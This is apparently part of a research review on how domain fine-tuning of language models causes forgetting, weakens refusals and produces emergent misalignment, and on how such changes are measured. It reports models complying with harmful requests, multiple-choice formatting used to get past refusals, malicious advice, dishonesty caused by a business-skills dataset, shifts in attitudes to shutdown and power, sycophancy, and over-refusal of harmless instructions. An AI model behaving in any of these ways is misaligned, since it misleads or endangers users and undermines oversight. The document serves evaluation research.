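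### Losses at different stages of training

Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 models with the versions they started from. Some of those starting versions were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others could already follow instructions.

| Training stage | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further general training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
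| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate, highest for mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Low to moderate, highest for culture and knowledge | Moderate to high, mainly mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

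The last two rows are closest to the case of a company that adapts a finished chat model. Training on small datasets caused little loss or gain. With large datasets, no single factor explained the results, although breadth of data seemed to help. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mix of subjects, showed low to moderate losses and moderate gains. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, lost a good deal and gained little.

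Some of those losses came from the format of the answers rather than from lost knowledge. When the options were numbers, the code models tended to reply with the number instead of the letter the test required. Other code-trained models put their answers inside Python programs. The scoring software marked such replies wrong. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their results for these models depend heavily on how the software extracts the answer, and that F_true may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

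### CapTrack's results for legal and medical models

*CapTrack* is the broadest of these studies and the closest to commercial practice, because Thede and colleagues built their legal training data for industrial use. Its CAN group (abilities) covers knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied documents, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rewording, unfamiliar topics and other languages. The WILL group (defaults) covers how readily the model answers, how much information it gives unprompted, and its style. The HOW group (execution) covers following instructions and output formats, using tools, handling long conversations and documents, and citing sources.

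To measure all this, Thede and colleagues adapted 28 existing benchmarks and drew 52 measures from them, 14 of which need a judge model. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 60,000 instructions with answers, DPO on 126,000 preference examples, or SFT followed by DPO. About half of the data was legal or medical, and the rest was general.

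*CapTrack* reports changes as percentages of the original score, not in percentage points. A change of −10% could mean a fall from 80 to 72 or from 50 to 45.

The legal fine-tune mentioned earlier, whose multilingual performance fell by 16.4%, was an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its verbosity also fell, by 4.3%. Its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed both changes.

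The legal training also brought this model little measurable benefit. Its score on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by between −0.8% and +0.1%, depending on the training method. Thede and colleagues note that public benchmarks may measure only part of what such training is meant to improve. Still, a developer with these results would have good reason to question whether to deploy the fine-tuned model.

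#### Instruction fine-tuning against DPO

Average scores fell much more after instruction fine-tuning (12.66%) than after DPO (2.43%). The two methods had used different amounts of data and different learning rates (the size of each update), so Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO runs with the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size as instruction fine-tuning. Average scores still fell by only 2.71% in these runs.

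Averaged over the seven models, LegalBench scores rose by about 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with instruction fine-tuning, so DPO's smaller losses did not come from learning less law. One likely reason for them is that DPO discourages large departures from a frozen copy of the original model. The matched experiment can't isolate that cause, because preference pairs and model answers are different kinds of training data even when their quantities match.

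In a smaller experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, three medium-sized models lost about 4% on average. Llama's instruction following and output formatting declined more than its other abilities.

#### Defaults changed more than abilities

The model families reacted very differently to the same legal instruction data:

| Change after legal instruction fine-tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
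|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Qwen looks the safest choice here except in other languages, where it was vulnerable. In those languages, Gemma barely changed and Llama's score fell by up to 29.4%. Small models lost more of their ability to cite the right source, but most measures showed no consistent trend with model size.

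The model's answers became less verbose because they had fewer and shorter sentences, and their length also varied less. Lawyers might welcome these changes. The lower coverage is harder to defend, because it means the shorter answers left out points that the reference answers contained.

The largest change in the study, and the hardest to interpret, was in how models responded to incomplete requests. Thede and colleagues tested this by cutting the last 100 tokens, including the question, from long prompts. After instruction fine-tuning, the score for handling these prompts fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma, as the models increasingly refused to answer.

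Whether this is a deterioration depends on what counts as a good response. One passage of the paper describes a good response as one that recognises the request is incomplete and replies appropriately, without inventing an answer or refusing. Another defines the score as how often the model attempts a response. By the second definition, a model that invented a question and answered it would score well. The default behaviour has clearly changed, but a developer would need to read the replies before deciding whether to reverse the change.

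Running DPO after instruction fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage rose from 14.1% below the original model's to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues caution that such a recovery may be superficial, since a model can regain its coverage score by padding its answers.

The models answered at temperature zero, which can hide a change in how often a behaviour occurs. Although Thede and colleagues evaluated every model three times, they don't report repeating the training with different seeds, so the figures for any one model include an unknown amount of random variation from training. The choice of judge matters less, since relative changes differed between judges by only about 1.1 percentage points.

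### Do general data, merging or LoRA help?

Thede and colleagues tested whether the legal content caused the forgetting by training medium-sized models on an equal amount of data from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. These models lost slightly more ability in mathematics and reasoning than models trained on the legal data, but less robustness to rewording. Removing the general half of the legal mixture helped some abilities and harmed others. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from further training itself rather than from the legal content, as in the first row of the earlier table of invented controls.

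*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports better results from mixing in other data. Replaying pretraining data, the text from a model's first and longest phase of training, greatly reduced forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. Using the replayed text to keep the model's predictions from changing worked better than simply training on it again.

The two findings may be compatible. The general half of *CapTrack*'s mixture came from public instruction datasets, which have their own style and may be unlike anything the original model was trained on. Training on such data can introduce new behaviours as well as preserve old ones. A developer who wants to preserve existing behaviour would probably do better to replay text that the original model was trained on or generated, and to penalise departures from its predictions on that text.

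Merging combines the weights of the two models after training. In the simplest version,

θ_merged = αθ_original + (1 − α)θ_adapted

where α sets how far to move back towards the original. Thede and colleagues tried several more selective versions as well, including one that keeps only the largest tenth of the weight changes. All of them gave the same trade-off: moving towards the original restored old abilities and gave up legal performance. LoRA behaved in the same way. Higher ranks and higher learning rates improved legal performance and increased forgetting.

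Harmon and colleagues had worse results with merging. For two of the three models they tried, mixing in even a little of the starting model damaged performance, in one case severely. They suggest that the two sets of weights may have drifted too far apart to average. Merging is easy to try because it needs no further training, but the result is a new model that needs the full set of tests.

### Gone, or only unexpressed?

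A wrong answer after fine-tuning has at least two possible explanations. The model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but respond to the prompt in some other way. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After supervised fine-tuning, its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. Two passes over 10,000 puzzles probably didn't erase everything the model knew about conversation. More plausibly, it had begun to treat every prompt like a puzzle, although Chen and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

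In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a language model infers from the prompt which of many tasks to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. On this account, the old ability survives and a different prompt can recover it. One of their methods was to translate the request into another language, which makes it look less like the fine-tuning data. Hou and colleagues describe later work by Zheng and others on "spurious forgetting", in which part of the measured decline is a recoverable loss of alignment with the task.

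An evaluator can test whether the adapted model has lost an ability or only needs a better prompt. They can start with a plain request, then spell out the task and the format, then add several worked examples, and also try another language or layout. The original model must answer the same prompts, because a better prompt may help it too. Suppose the original scores 80% and the adapted model 55% on the plain request. If worked examples raise the scores to 84% and 81%, the adapted model had kept most of the ability. If the scores are 84% and 60%, the examples have closed almost none of the gap.

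The second result would still not prove that the ability is gone, because some other prompt might work. Brief retraining is a stronger test. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little further training revived forgotten abilities. But retraining may also teach the knowledge afresh. To distinguish the two, evaluators can retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. If the facts are unrelated, learning the first half can't teach the model the second, so any recovery there must come from something the model had kept. Retraining on unrelated material in the same format would show whether practice with the format alone explains the improvement.

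#### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long an unexpressed ability survives. They used an artificial grammar because they needed a language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into two, and each of those expands again until there are 16 tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. Luo and colleagues trained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansions.

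They then measured how often the models wrote the deleted expansions and whether the models still understood them. Two results showed that they did. The activations stayed almost the same when a deleted expansion replaced its permitted synonym, and the models could still predict a permitted continuation after reading deleted expansions.

Production fell quickly from one half to almost zero. Understanding stayed nearly intact and began to fail only after fine-tuning for orders of magnitude longer.

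The two declines also depended differently on the learning rate η. The time until the models stopped producing the deleted expansions was proportional to 1/η, while the time until they stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of production to successive updates that push the weights in a consistent direction, so that after t steps the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. They attribute the loss of understanding to random variation between batches of training data, which moves the weights in random directions. These random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t.

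Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time needed to change the behaviour but quadruples the time before the underlying ability is lost. So a developer who trains slowly and stops once the behaviour has changed should lose less of that ability than one who trains fast or continues long afterwards. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values also delayed or prevented the loss. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, could speed it up.

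In a second experiment, which used real languages, Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on passages in English or French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. For some time it could still use a French passage to predict an English continuation, and it recovered its French immediately if French returned to the training data. After roughly 100 steps, its internal handling of French began to deteriorate and relearning became much harder. The result was similar for English and Turkish, which have less in common.

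The figure of 100 steps comes from that small model and can't be assumed to hold for others. In two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the same separation appeared only in some cases. The main experiments also removed part of what a model had learned without adding anything, whereas legal or medical fine-tuning adds new material. They are good evidence that a model can keep an ability it no longer shows, but weaker evidence of how long a large commercial model would keep it.

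An unexpressed ability is no more useful than a lost one to a user who never sees the right prompt. The difference matters to the developer, though, because a system prompt or a few hundred examples may bring back an unexpressed ability, while a lost one needs proper retraining or an earlier checkpoint. It also matters when the developer wanted to remove a behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, because a model that no longer shows the behaviour may still be capable of it.

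### Can changes on the new task predict forgetting?

All the tests so far require someone to choose which old abilities to check. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs only the new task. They found that forgetting tracked how far the adapted model's answers had diverged from the original's on inputs from the new task:

D = average over prompts x of Σ π₀(y | x) log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

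The sum is over possible answers y. The original model assigns each answer probability π₀, and the adapted model assigns it π. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when both models assign the same probability to every answer.

Suppose the original model chooses between two good answers with equal probability. If the adapted model prefers one of them 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.51, using natural logarithms. At 99% to 1%, it is 1.61. The divergence is large when the adapted model almost never gives an answer that the original often gave, even if the remaining answer is just as good. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so evaluators sample some from the original model and average the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the adapted model's.

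On the small image-classification task described earlier, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Swapping the two models in the divergence gave an R² of 0.93. The size of the weight changes gave 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure, and the size of the activation changes gave 0.52 to 0.55. For language models, the divergence had a lower R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates. They have no explanation for why divergence on a new task should harm performance on old ones, and they didn't test the largest models.

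Chen and colleagues tested the claim on two small models, three training tasks and three training methods. Across all 18 combinations, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, an R² of only about 0.27.

Much of that weakness comes from pooling the tasks. Within each task, the correlation calculated from Chen and colleagues' published figures is 0.75 for models trained on instruction following, 0.90 for knowledge questions and 0.90 for Countdown. The divergences for the three tasks are on very different scales, so a threshold set on one task would not work on another. A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks, while the same model trained by SFT on knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

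Even within a task, most of the correlation between divergence and forgetting reflects the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and low forgetting throughout. When two versions of SFT were compared, the one that diverged less sometimes forgot more. On knowledge questions, for example, a Llama model trained on its own correct answers diverged less than one trained on a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9).

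That result also suggests that training answers can cause forgetting even when they resemble what the model would already write, since the original model wrote these answers and training on them still caused severe forgetting. Forgetting became mild or disappeared when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The answers may need to stay close to what the model would write as it changes, and a single batch written before training soon stops being close.

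A test closer to domain adaptation gave a less favourable result. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the divergence in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters after training on new knowledge. On one dataset, larger divergence correlated moderately with more forgetting. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was calculated from only six fine-tuned models, so it could easily have come out differently by chance. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless explicitly assumes the relationship between divergence and forgetting to derive how much extra forgetting a mismatched teacher model should cause, so the derivation is only as reliable as that assumption.

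Divergence is most useful for comparing several fine-tunes of one model on one dataset. If two checkpoints perform equally well on contracts, the one with lower divergence is probably the better choice, so it makes sense to run the more resource-intensive tests on it first. A low divergence can't replace those tests. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, a modified loss stopped lowering the probability of the deleted expansions once they had become rare. The model's output stabilized, but its understanding of those expansions eroded as quickly as it had with the original loss.

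## Does adaptation weaken safety?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. Further fine-tuning often weakens these refusals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. But the effect varies so much between models, training methods and tests that a developer can't know how large it is for a particular model without measuring it.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary of that work, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model both gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Other researchers found a similar effect after training on school arithmetic. Luxi He and colleagues found that the harmless examples that weakened safety most tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics.

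*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking-support service, a kind of data that many companies hold. It then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. On average, the original models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the requests. After fine-tuning, the share fell to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

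Fraser and colleagues separated the effect of new content from the effect of training itself by having a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then training it on them. The resulting model was much less harmful than the same model trained on the answers supplied with the datasets. With Dolly, its safety improved after one pass through the data but ended slightly below where it had started. Most of the damage therefore came from content or formatting in the supplied answers that was new to the model. This fits the earlier finding that forgetting depends on how much the training answers differ from what the model would already write.

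### Fifteen measures before and after training

Refusing harmful requests is only one of the habits that fine-tuning may disturb. Elcock and colleagues took four Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and adapted each to mathematics and to programming, once by SFT and once by RLVR. Their 15 measures fall into six groups:

- **Safety:** refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal).
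- **Factuality:** telling the truth and not inventing facts.
- **Stability of opinions:** holding the same view when the wording changes, and not giving way to the user's view.
- **Social harm:** toxic language and stereotypes.
- **Controllability:** six measures, including attitudes to correction, shutdown and power.
- **Instruction following:** keeping to explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

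Four models and 15 measures give 60 comparisons with the original models for each training method. SFT changed scores by 4.96 percentage points on average. With a 5-point margin, scores shifted in 18 comparisons, were equivalent in 32 and were indeterminate in 10. The changes ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points, and the largest were in safety and controllability. RLVR changed scores by 1.53 points on average, with 3 comparisons showing a shift, 47 equivalent and 10 indeterminate.

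All three RLVR shifts occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but its rate of hallucination (making things up) rose because it attempted more of the questions in the hallucination test.

These averages probably understate how much SFT changed the models. Each of the 60 results is an average over the mathematics and programming versions, so a rise in one would partly cancel a fall in the other. Some measures also combine several subtests, and scores on individual subtests changed by as much as 67.6 points.

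The gap between SFT and RLVR may not come entirely from the methods. SFT used a learning rate four times as high as RLVR in mathematics and twice as high in programming, and it ran for about twice as many steps. The RLVR runs also included a small penalty for departing from the original model. Elcock and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown. The experiment is a fair comparison of two typical training recipes, and its result agrees with the smaller losses of ability under reinforcement learning described earlier.

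Most of the controllability questions offer two answers, A and B, and the score depends on which letter the model assigns a higher probability. A change in the score shows that the model answers written questions about power or shutdown differently, which is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent.

#### A penalty for departing from the original

Elcock and colleagues then added a penalty to SFT:

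loss = SFT loss + β × average of Σ π(t) log[π(t) / π₀(t)]

The sum runs over every possible next token t. The original model gives that token probability π₀(t), and the model in training gives it π(t). The sum is the KL divergence from the previous section with the two models swapped, so it grows when the model in training gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

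They tried three values of β on two 3-billion-parameter models. Counting the subtests separately gave 112 comparisons.

| β | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

A weak penalty made little difference, while the strongest one halved the average change. Even with the strongest penalty, most of the comparisons that showed no shift also did not pass the equivalence test, leaving 53 of the 112 comparisons indeterminate. The penalty also reduces welcome changes.

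#### When the shift appears

Stopping SFT early is unlikely to prevent these changes. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, instruction following had already fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint tested and was down 11.8 points by the end of training. Other measures followed a different course, such as sycophancy, which got worse early in training and then partly recovered. Under RLVR, most scores stayed near their starting values throughout.

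The model's activations kept moving away from the original model's even while some of its behavioural scores were recovering. A developer who looked only at the final score could miss both the earlier deterioration and the continuing internal change.

For seven of the traits, Elcock and colleagues compared the internal changes with the behavioural ones. Two average activations define a trait's direction, one for examples that show the trait and one for examples that do not. The researchers divided the distance between these averages in the adapted model by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means that the adapted model separates the two kinds of example less clearly. SFT changed this separation substantially for refusal and power-seeking but only slightly for stereotypes, while RLVR largely preserved it.

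Across checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven traits. The correlation was weakest for coordination with other AI systems (0.57) and strongest for power-seeking (−0.95). For refusal it was 0.81 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.92). The intervals for these correlations are probably too narrow, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another and so provide less evidence than separate runs would.

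The correlations also differ in sign, with power-seeking and sycophancy negative and the other five positive. A smaller separation is therefore useful as a warning that something has changed, but it can't be read as good or bad until someone has checked how it relates to behaviour.

### Medical and legal models

Mathematics and programming are convenient for research because software can check the answers. An unsafe answer may do more damage in medicine and law, where the evidence on whether adaptation weakens safety is less consistent.

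Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and open models that the researchers had adapted under controlled conditions. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and the same model often improved on one safety test but got worse on another. A developer therefore can't rely on safety results for the original model, and a single test of the adapted model may also mislead.

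Nakao and Takemoto (2026) also found mixed results when they compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Each model directed a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, including one to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. A judge model counted a violation whenever the response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

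Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). The direction of the difference depended partly on the model family. The UltraMedical models had lower rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher rates. MedGemma's rate was higher than its counterpart's at 4 billion parameters and lower at 27 billion.

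This result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is harmless. With only 14 pairs, the average effect is indeterminate in the sense defined earlier, and it combines increases and decreases that matter to anyone choosing a particular model. Many of the medical models were also built on Llama, and Llama models had an average violation rate of 80.7% in this test, which left limited room for fine-tuning to make them worse.

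#### One pair in detail

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. Here safety means giving sound clinical judgements when the information is messy, rather than refusing harmful requests. Each model received each case in a clean form and again with one of six complications, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or events out of order. Each complication was tested on 40 cases.

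In the hardest test for the medical version, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings. For example, a patient might deny drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage. The original model judged 33 cases correctly without the contradiction and reversed 9 of those judgements (27%) when it was added. The medical version judged 28 correctly and reversed 14 (50%). In another test, the researchers changed only the patient's sex, age or place of residence, which altered the original model's judgement in 6 of 40 cases and the medical version's in 13.

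Shen and colleagues write that the medical version did worse on every safety-relevant dimension, but in their own figures its score for emotional accounts rose from 0.05 to 0.27 on an index of how efficiently a model extracts relevant information. This improvement has little practical importance because both scores are very poor compared with the best model's, which was above 6. The index is also hard to interpret. By the published formula it can't exceed about 3.3, so the description probably leaves out a scaling factor.

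The evidence that the medical version is worse than the original is also limited. The study's significance test for contradictions shows that the complication changed the medical version's judgements, but not that it changed them more than the original's. If the two models' results are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about −1 to 47 points for reversal rates and about −1 to 36 points for changes in patient details. The clearest difference is that the original judged 24 of 40 contradiction cases correctly both times and the medical version 14 of 40, a gap of 25 points with an interval of about 4 to 46. The medical version is probably worse, but how much worse is very uncertain, and the evidence comes from one model and one fine-tune.

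Neither of these medical comparisons includes a legal model, and both measure something different from a general refusal test. A general refusal test alone can reveal a large change. In *SafeTune* (2026), a clinical assistant's refusal rate fell by 29.5 points while its score on medical exam questions barely changed.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data can also cause a model to misbehave more broadly, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. According to Kaplan's summary, the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

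The most informative control used the same insecure code but presented it as educational. That training had little effect on unrelated answers, so the flaws in the code can't explain the result by themselves. A likely explanation is that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer, since providing flawed code for a lesson is helpful but giving it to someone without warning is a betrayal.

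Not every model reacts strongly. Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected in the original study, and the nine open models that Dickson fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. But a model that resists one kind of data may not resist another. Kaplan cites later work in which bad medical advice made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model misaligned. In a comparison of training topics across six models, bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most damaging. Both could turn up by accident in data for a professional assistant.

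The size of the effect also depends on how much fine-tuning can change the model and on how evaluators test it. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that accepts both images and text. Misalignment rose steadily with the LoRA rank. At rank 128, the misalignment score was about 41 on text-only tests and 71 on those that combined text with images, so a text-only evaluation would have missed much of the problem.

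Emergent misalignment and the erosion of refusals by harmless data can occur together, but they need different tests. Erosion shows up when the model complies with a harmful request. A developer who tests only such requests could overlook emergent misalignment, which can show up as malicious advice in response to an innocent question, such as what to do on a dull afternoon. In Kaplan's medical fine-tunes, refusals fell somewhat even after training on correct advice, but self-interest grew only after training on harmful advice, and grew more at higher doses.

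The remedy also depends on what caused the change. Removing harmful examples should help if they were the cause. If ordinary customer messages caused it, there may be nothing obviously wrong to remove, and the developer will need to change the training method or add data that preserves refusals.

### Can the safety tests be trusted?

Some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on harmless data and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four sets. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, a judge model, classified as harmful for the version of each model that performed best on its new task.

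| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School arithmetic | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science, answered with one letter | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Reading questions, answered true or false | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The harmfulness rate rose in 11 of the 16 fine-tuned models, but by less than 3 points in eight of them. The two largest rises both followed training on one-letter answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined replies from one such Qwen 4B model and found mostly single characters. Llama Guard often labelled these replies unsafe, although answering "C" to a request for help with a crime provides no help. These labels wrongly counted the model's inability to answer coherently as a loss of safety.

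The same error can make a remedy look better than it is. SafeLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the weight changes to preserve the effects of earlier safety training. The Qwen 4B model trained on one-letter answers had a harmfulness rate of about 5% with SafeLoRA and 48.7% without it. But SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so part of the apparent gain in safety probably came from the judge being able to classify them.

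Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring *perplexity* alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a high value often means the text is incoherent. Reading a sample of the replies also helps, because a model can write fluent text that doesn't answer the question.

A lack of capability can make a model look safe as well as unsafe. In Shen and colleagues' study, a Qwen model compressed to save memory reversed fewer of its judgements about clinical priority than GPT-5 did, although it extracted far less information from noisy accounts. A model that largely misses a complication is unlikely to change its answer in response. Excessive refusal can also make a model look safe. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder about responsible behaviour to the prompts of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model, its refusal rate on harmless instructions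 rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A safety evaluation therefore also needs to test harmless requests.

#### Different tests, different conclusions

Safety tests can contradict each other even when the model's answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school arithmetic was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, but less safe on a second test set, made up of requests with plainly harmful intent. Anyone who ran only one of these tests would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other contradicted.

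Judges may also measure different things, such as whether the model complied or whether its reply was harmful. A model can comply harmlessly, for example by answering a request for an insult with something too mild to hurt anyone. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while compliance rose overall. Fraser and colleagues found a related difference when they scored the toxicity of replies to requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly raised toxicity in a Mistral model but changed it much less in a Llama model, even though the Llama model complied with more requests.

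Studies disagree about whether longer training makes a model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high over five passes through the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose during the first one or two passes and then declined. Earlier studies also disagree with one another. Even with the same data and settings, a different random seed could change the harmfulness rate by 9 points.

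These problems make small changes and precise rankings of remedies hard to trust, but they don't explain the whole effect. Fraser and colleagues found higher harmfulness with both models and both datasets, and their training data called for ordinary written answers rather than single letters. The booking-support result is also too large to be random variation, though a fall in strong refusals doesn't measure how much harmful help the models then gave.

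A standard test may also miss failures in the format that the adapted model will use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions to match the new task, so a model trained to choose among options would face harmful requests in multiple-choice form. They cite Yuheng Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that this change of format alone could get past a model's refusals.

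## How can changes be found that nobody thought to test for?

Every test described so far measures a behaviour that someone chose in advance. *CapTrack* has 52 measures and Elcock and colleagues used 15, but a change outside those lists would not affect any score. More tests help only up to a point, because nobody can list all the ways a legal or medical model might change.

The training data often gives little warning. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. After deploying Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic discovered that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets from the data. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

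Researchers can let the original and fine-tuned models answer freely, then search the answers for differences, a method called *model diffing*. A language model can do the search, but it may report coincidences as patterns, so the differences it reports need to be tested separately.

### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that compares an original model with a modified version in six steps:

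1. Group the prompts. Software turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, then puts similar prompts into one cluster. Sentences about actors might form one cluster and sentences about churches another.
2. Collect answers from both models to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.
3. Set some prompts aside for testing. All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split.
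4. Propose a difference. A language model reads 20 answers from each model in one cluster and describes, in 100 words at most, how their content differs.
5. Test the description. A second language model reads it along with one of the answers set aside, without knowing which model wrote that answer. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
6. Keep the descriptions whose scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

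The model that proposed the differences then sorts the surviving descriptions into themes. The themes are not statistically tested themselves, so a developer who wants to act on one should go back to the descriptions in it.

Step 6 measures separation by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two answers from the original model score 80 and 60, and two from the modified model score 70 and 50. The original model's answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

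Weak differences take more judgements to confirm. With N judgements, half on each model's answers, a description passes when its AUC exceeds roughly

0.5 + z/√(3N)

where z grows with the strictness of the test. At a strict threshold suited to 135 descriptions, 120 judgements require an AUC of about 0.68 and 400 judgements about 0.60. Pope and colleagues used 120 judgements per description for the modification they expected to be largest and 400 for the one they expected to be smallest. The whole procedure cost about $0.09 per description, not counting the computing needed to generate the answers.

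### Recovering 36 planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds real differences by planting some. They instructed a Gemini model to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in acquiring power or a belief in Taoism, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, always searching for the planted trait with prompts written about the other 35.

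In every run, at least one description matched the planted trait, but this is a generous standard because a run could have up to 35 descriptions. The share of clusters that revealed the trait is more informative, and it averaged 65%. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94 on new prompts from their own cluster and 0.88 on prompts from other clusters. A judge model labelled the matches, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other (77% of the time).

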